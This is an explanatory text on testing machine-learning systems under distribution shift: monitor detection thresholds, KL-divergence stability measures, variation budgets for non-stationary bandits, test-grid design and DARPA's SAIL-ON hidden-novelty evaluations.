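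A test should include some faults that the system can't recover from. If a thermometer sticks at 19 °C, a heating controller can't hold the room at an exact temperature, but it can detect the fault, switch to a fixed timetable and alert someone. The tester should score that safe response instead of recovery.

### Starting at the edge of detection

The oracle limits how severe a useful recovery test can be. The tester can use a monitor to find a starting point at the mild end of the scale.

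Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 labelled examples a month and the normal error rate is 10%. The measured rate then varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. If the monitor raises an alarm at three standard deviations above normal, its threshold is 12.8%. A change that raises the true error rate to 12.8% triggers the alarm about half the time, and one that raises it to 14.3% triggers it 90% of the time. Tests at 11%, 13%, 14% and 16% would show how well the monitor performs across this range. The Trendyol study tested nothing between its weak and strong drifts.

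The smallest detectable change depends on the sample size, though, and has little to do with harm. If the same company makes a million decisions a month, a rise in the error rate from 10% to 11% adds 10,000 errors, but the monitor has only about a 3% chance of raising an alarm that month. The tester should therefore include some changes that the monitor will probably miss, especially if the system updates continuously without waiting for an alarm.

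### Searching for the breaking point

In an ordinary stress test, a bank assumes a recession of a certain size and calculates its losses. A reverse stress test starts with a failure, such as the bank running out of capital, and works back to the events that could cause it. A developer can do the same by choosing an unacceptable error rate and looking for the smallest change that produces it.

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, argue that it is easier to choose a tolerable loss than the size of a shift. Engineers can usually say what loss they would accept, but few can name a plausible size for a shift between two probability distributions.

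Let P be the distribution of the current data, Q a changed distribution, R the loss on a single case and y the highest acceptable average loss. The stability of the system is

I = the smallest KL(Q‖P) for which the average of R under Q is at least y.

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also measured how far GPT-2 had moved from its original version. It is the sum of Q(x) × ln(Q(x)/P(x)) over all possible cases x. Its unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms.

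For a classifier that is wrong on 10% of cases now and must not reach 20%, R is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The smallest change that reaches the limit doubles the share of errors and reduces the share of correct answers from 90% to 80%:

I = 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.139 − 0.094 = 0.044 nats.

In a sample of 1,000 cases, the 100 errors now count as 200 and the 900 correct answers as 800. Each error therefore has 2.25 times the weight of a correct answer.

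With more complicated losses, the tester doesn't have to search through every possible distribution. An equivalent formula requires a search for only one number, λ:

I = the largest value of λy − ln(average of e^(λR) under P).

The most damaging distribution weights each case in proportion to e^(λR), so cases with higher losses count for more. In the example, λ is 0.81, so e^λ is the same factor of 2.25.

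Sampling makes the nat easier to interpret. If nothing has changed and the tester draws m independent cases, the probability that at least 20% of them are errors is no more than e^(−0.044m). For 100 cases, this upper bound is 1.2%, and the exact probability is about 0.2%. These figures don't measure how likely a real shift of that size is, because they assume that conditions stay the same.

### Limiting the search to plausible changes

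A serious weakness of the 0.044 figure is that it is the same for every classifier with a 10% error rate, whatever kinds of mistake the classifier makes. The calculation picks out exactly the cases the model gets wrong, which a real change in the population is unlikely to do.

The lender from the section on natural shift shows a way round this. Let 20% of its applicants be self-employed. Model A is wrong about 10% of applicants in both groups. Model B is wrong about 5% of employees and 30% of self-employed applicants, which also averages 10%. If only the mix of the two groups can change, model A never reaches an error rate of 20%. Model B reaches it when the self-employed share rises to 60%, and the divergence is

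0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) = 0.38 nats.

This is nearly nine times the unrestricted figure. It also describes a change that the lender can understand and inject by resampling old records.

Namkoong and colleagues used a restricted search of this kind on an American health survey. They trained three models on 2015 data to predict whether people with low incomes had recently visited a doctor. They allowed only ten variables to shift, including employment, education and hospital stays, and set the limit at an error rate of 44%, about three times the current rate.

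| Model | Error in 2015 | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 14.9% | 0.64 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 |

On data from later years, up to 2018, the boosted trees performed much worse, while the other two models did not. The boosted trees had relied too heavily on the number of home visits by health workers, which changed over time. The stability scores had therefore identified the weakest model, which the 2015 error rates had not, but they poorly predicted how much the models would differ. The random forest scored much closer to the boosted trees than to logistic regression, yet it performed about as well as logistic regression in later years.

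The same study also compared three rules for choosing which job in a queue to serve next. A trained neural network had the lowest average cost (1,869, against 1,904 for a simple priority rule), but the priority rule had higher stability (0.236 against 0.225). In simulations where jobs arrived faster or took longer, the priority rule was clearly more robust. The gap in stability was small at the chosen limit but grew at higher limits, so a tester should calculate stability at several limits. Very high limits need more data because the result then depends on the few cases with the highest costs.

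In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) give the tester finer control by letting them choose which variables may shift and which must keep their distribution. For a given share of cases, such as 40%, the method then finds those on which the model is expected to do worst, while keeping the distribution of the fixed variables unchanged.

One study tested a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, with data from one hospital's emergency department. To examine what would happen if doctors ordered laboratory tests differently for the same patients, the study held fixed the patients' demographics and whether they had sepsis. Without such restrictions, the worst case for a diagnostic model had a very different age distribution, which would have confused a change in doctors' habits with a change in patients.

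Doctors ordered the tests for 11% of patients at this hospital and 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. The worst-case sample with a 23% ordering rate contained 39% of the first hospital's patients, and the model's estimated accuracy on it roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital. This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison, and the model's accuracy fell only slightly even though the ordering rate was about twice as high. The method might be less accurate for a larger shift.

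### Cases that are missing from the data

All these calculations reweight existing cases, so they can't create a kind of case that the data don't contain, just as resampling X-rays couldn't in the COVID-19 study. If P(x) is zero and Q(x) is not, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. Subbaswamy and colleagues make the same point about using emergency department records to predict a model's performance in intensive care, where events occur that never occur in an emergency department.

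Namkoong and colleagues consider this a minor limitation because they usually apply the formula to losses rather than to the cases themselves. If a new disease causes errors of a size already seen, the formula can represent it as an increase in the share of errors. But the tester learns only that errors would have to double, and still has no X-rays for the test. Those have to come from another hospital, a simulator or an expert who can describe what the new cases would look like.

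The calculations also assume a fixed model. With an adaptive system, the tester has to inject the change and let the system run. If the system recovers when 10% of labels change and collapses at 20%, the next test could use 15%. Six such steps narrow a starting range of 0% to 40% to about 0.6 percentage points around the breaking point. This method works only if larger changes are always harder to recover from, which was not the case for randomly flipped rewards. The tester should therefore run a few widely spaced tests first.

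### A budget for repeated change

A single number for severity is also inadequate when conditions change more than once. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) introduced the variation budget, which limits the total change over a run. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) applied it to an agent that repeatedly chooses between several actions. At each step, the tester adds the largest change in any action's average reward to a running total, which may not exceed the budget V.

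They proved that with K actions and T steps, the lowest worst-case regret any agent can guarantee grows in proportion to

(K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

apart from a factor that depends on the logarithm of K. Regret here means dynamic regret, and eight times the budget doubles it. If the budget stays the same while the run becomes eight times as long, the average loss per step halves. But if the budget grows in proportion to the length of the run, the average loss never shrinks towards zero, because the agent's knowledge goes out of date as fast as it can replace it.

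The formula describes a rate of growth and doesn't predict the loss in a particular test. A method can have the best possible rate and still be useless in practice. *DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that MASTER, a leading method, needs a run of at least 143 billion steps before its detector can raise an alarm. At 1,000 steps a second, that would take about four and a half years.

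Very different changes can also use the same budget. In the earlier example with two actions, A's average reward fell from 0.7 to 0.3 while B's stayed at 0.5. That single drop uses a budget of 0.4, and so do 400 successive drops of 0.001. The table compares two of the earlier learners under both changes, ignoring random variation.

| | One drop of 0.4 | 400 drops of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward lost by the learner with a step size of 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.06 |
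| Reward lost by the learner that averages all trials | 200 | 220 |
| Largest difference between successive windows of 50 trials | 0.4 | 0.05 |

The fast learner follows the gradual decline almost perfectly, while the averaging learner does slightly worse than after the sudden drop. Unlike the fast learner, a detector that compares successive windows has more trouble with the gradual decline. If each reward is 0 or 1, the difference between two windows varies by about 0.1 through chance alone. The detector can easily pick up the sudden drop, but it can't distinguish the gradual decline from this random variation. One large change therefore tests how quickly a system discards an outdated estimate, and many small changes test whether it can track a decline in which no single step looks unusual.

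A budget can also overstate the difficulty. If the rewards for A and B fall by 0.4 together, the best action stays the same and the agent loses nothing by ignoring the change. A reward that alternates between 0.70 and 0.69 for 40 steps also uses up about 0.4, though it never moves more than 0.01 from its starting value. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under Lp,q-Variation Measures* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2017) proposes a measure that gives a lower total when changes affect only a short period or a small part of the possible inputs. The tester should report the pattern of change along with the budget.

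### Building the test grid

The tester can combine these methods by taking realistic sizes from past records, using the monitor and the oracle to identify which sizes will be informative, and running a search to find the breaking point. A first grid for the company that sorts messages might look like this.

| Property | Settings |
|---|---|
| Size | 1.1%, 5%, 9% or 18% of labels changed |
| Speed | All at once, or spread over 5,000 examples |
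| Duration | New conditions last for 2,000 or 20,000 examples once complete |
| Recurrence | The old rule then returns, or a third rule replaces the second |

This makes 32 combinations. With ten random seeds per combination, the adaptive system needs 320 runs, and running the frozen and oracle baselines the same way brings the total to 960. If that is too many, the tester can vary one property at a time and add the combinations that seem most dangerous. The grid also needs runs without any change, to count false alarms and unnecessary adaptation.

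If changes come at fixed intervals, a developer can tune the system to the schedule, as with the resets that suited regular changes but not irregular ones. Gerogiannis and colleagues avoid this by drawing the time between changes at random. In runs of 50,000 steps, their three settings give average intervals of about 76, 660 and 5,700 steps. They separately test slow drift over the whole run. Keplinger and colleagues also distinguish between changes during an agent's attempt at a task and changes between attempts. An agent that needs a complete attempt to learn anything may cope only with changes between attempts.

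The developer should write down the pass criteria before the first run. For changes of up to 9%, the company might require the system to reach 90% of the oracle's accuracy within 2,000 examples in at least nine of ten runs, and never to finish below the frozen baseline. For changes of 18%, it might require only an alarm and a safe handover to staff. If the developer chooses the criteria afterwards, a useless system can easily look successful. If such a system has a 5% chance of looking good in each of 32 independent combinations, it has an 81% chance of looking good in at least one.

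### Changes that the developers have not seen

Developers who know the grid can still build a system that handles those 32 combinations and little else. To prevent this, another team can keep some changes secret until the final test. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, did this on a large scale from 2019 to 2023 in its Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) programme.

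In the programme's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), DARPA assigned creating changes and building adaptive systems to different teams. It asked for changes that the system builders could not easily predict, and preferred software that generates new changes to software that picks from a long list. According to *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), the programme had six evaluation teams and ten design teams, with a firewall between them. Ted Senator, who co-wrote that paper, managed the programme.

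Each trial began under normal conditions, and the evaluators then introduced a change at a point unknown to the system. They ran the same tasks with a baseline that could not adapt. One of their measures divides the system's performance after the change by the sum of the system's and the baseline's performance. If the system wins 60% of games and the baseline wins 40%, the score is 0.6. A score of 0.5 means that adapting brought no benefit. Win rates of 6% and 4% also give 0.6, so the original figures should be reported with the score.

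The number of elements changed can be a misleading measure of severity. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) gives an example from Monopoly, one of its test environments. A player normally has to own both dark blue properties before building on either. If the evaluators turn one of them lime green, its owner can build on it without owning the other, which changes the best strategy. If they turn both lime green, the game is practically the same as before, even though twice as many properties have changed.

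One design team's results, reported in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), suggest that the evaluators' difficulty ratings were unreliable too. Each trial consisted of 100 games against three standard opponents, and a change introduced during one game stayed in place for the rest. Without any change, the team's agent won 76% of games.

| Kind of change | Rated easy | Rated medium | Rated hard |
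|---|---|---|---|
| New classes of object | 71% | 65% | 29% |
| Altered attributes, such as colours or prices | 70% | 94% | 62% |
| Altered representation, such as the board's layout | 75% | 78% | 82% |

Only the first row follows the ratings throughout. In the last row, the agent won more often as the rated difficulty increased, although it detected only 32% of the hard changes. Across the whole programme, Holder and colleagues found no clear way to measure difficulty in advance, partly because it depends on the system's abilities. They also found that good performance after a change did not depend directly on detecting it. Some systems coped without adapting because their approach didn't rely on the details that had changed.

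DARPA also planned to use evaluations halfway through each phase to lower any targets that had proved too ambitious. That is reasonable in exploratory research, but a company that did the same when deciding whether to release a product would be changing its standard to fit the results.

Holder and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the changes, and the methods for generating them, made it difficult for peer reviewers to verify the results. A company could publish the withheld changes after the final test so that others can repeat it. It would then need new changes for the next version of the system, because its developers would know the old ones.
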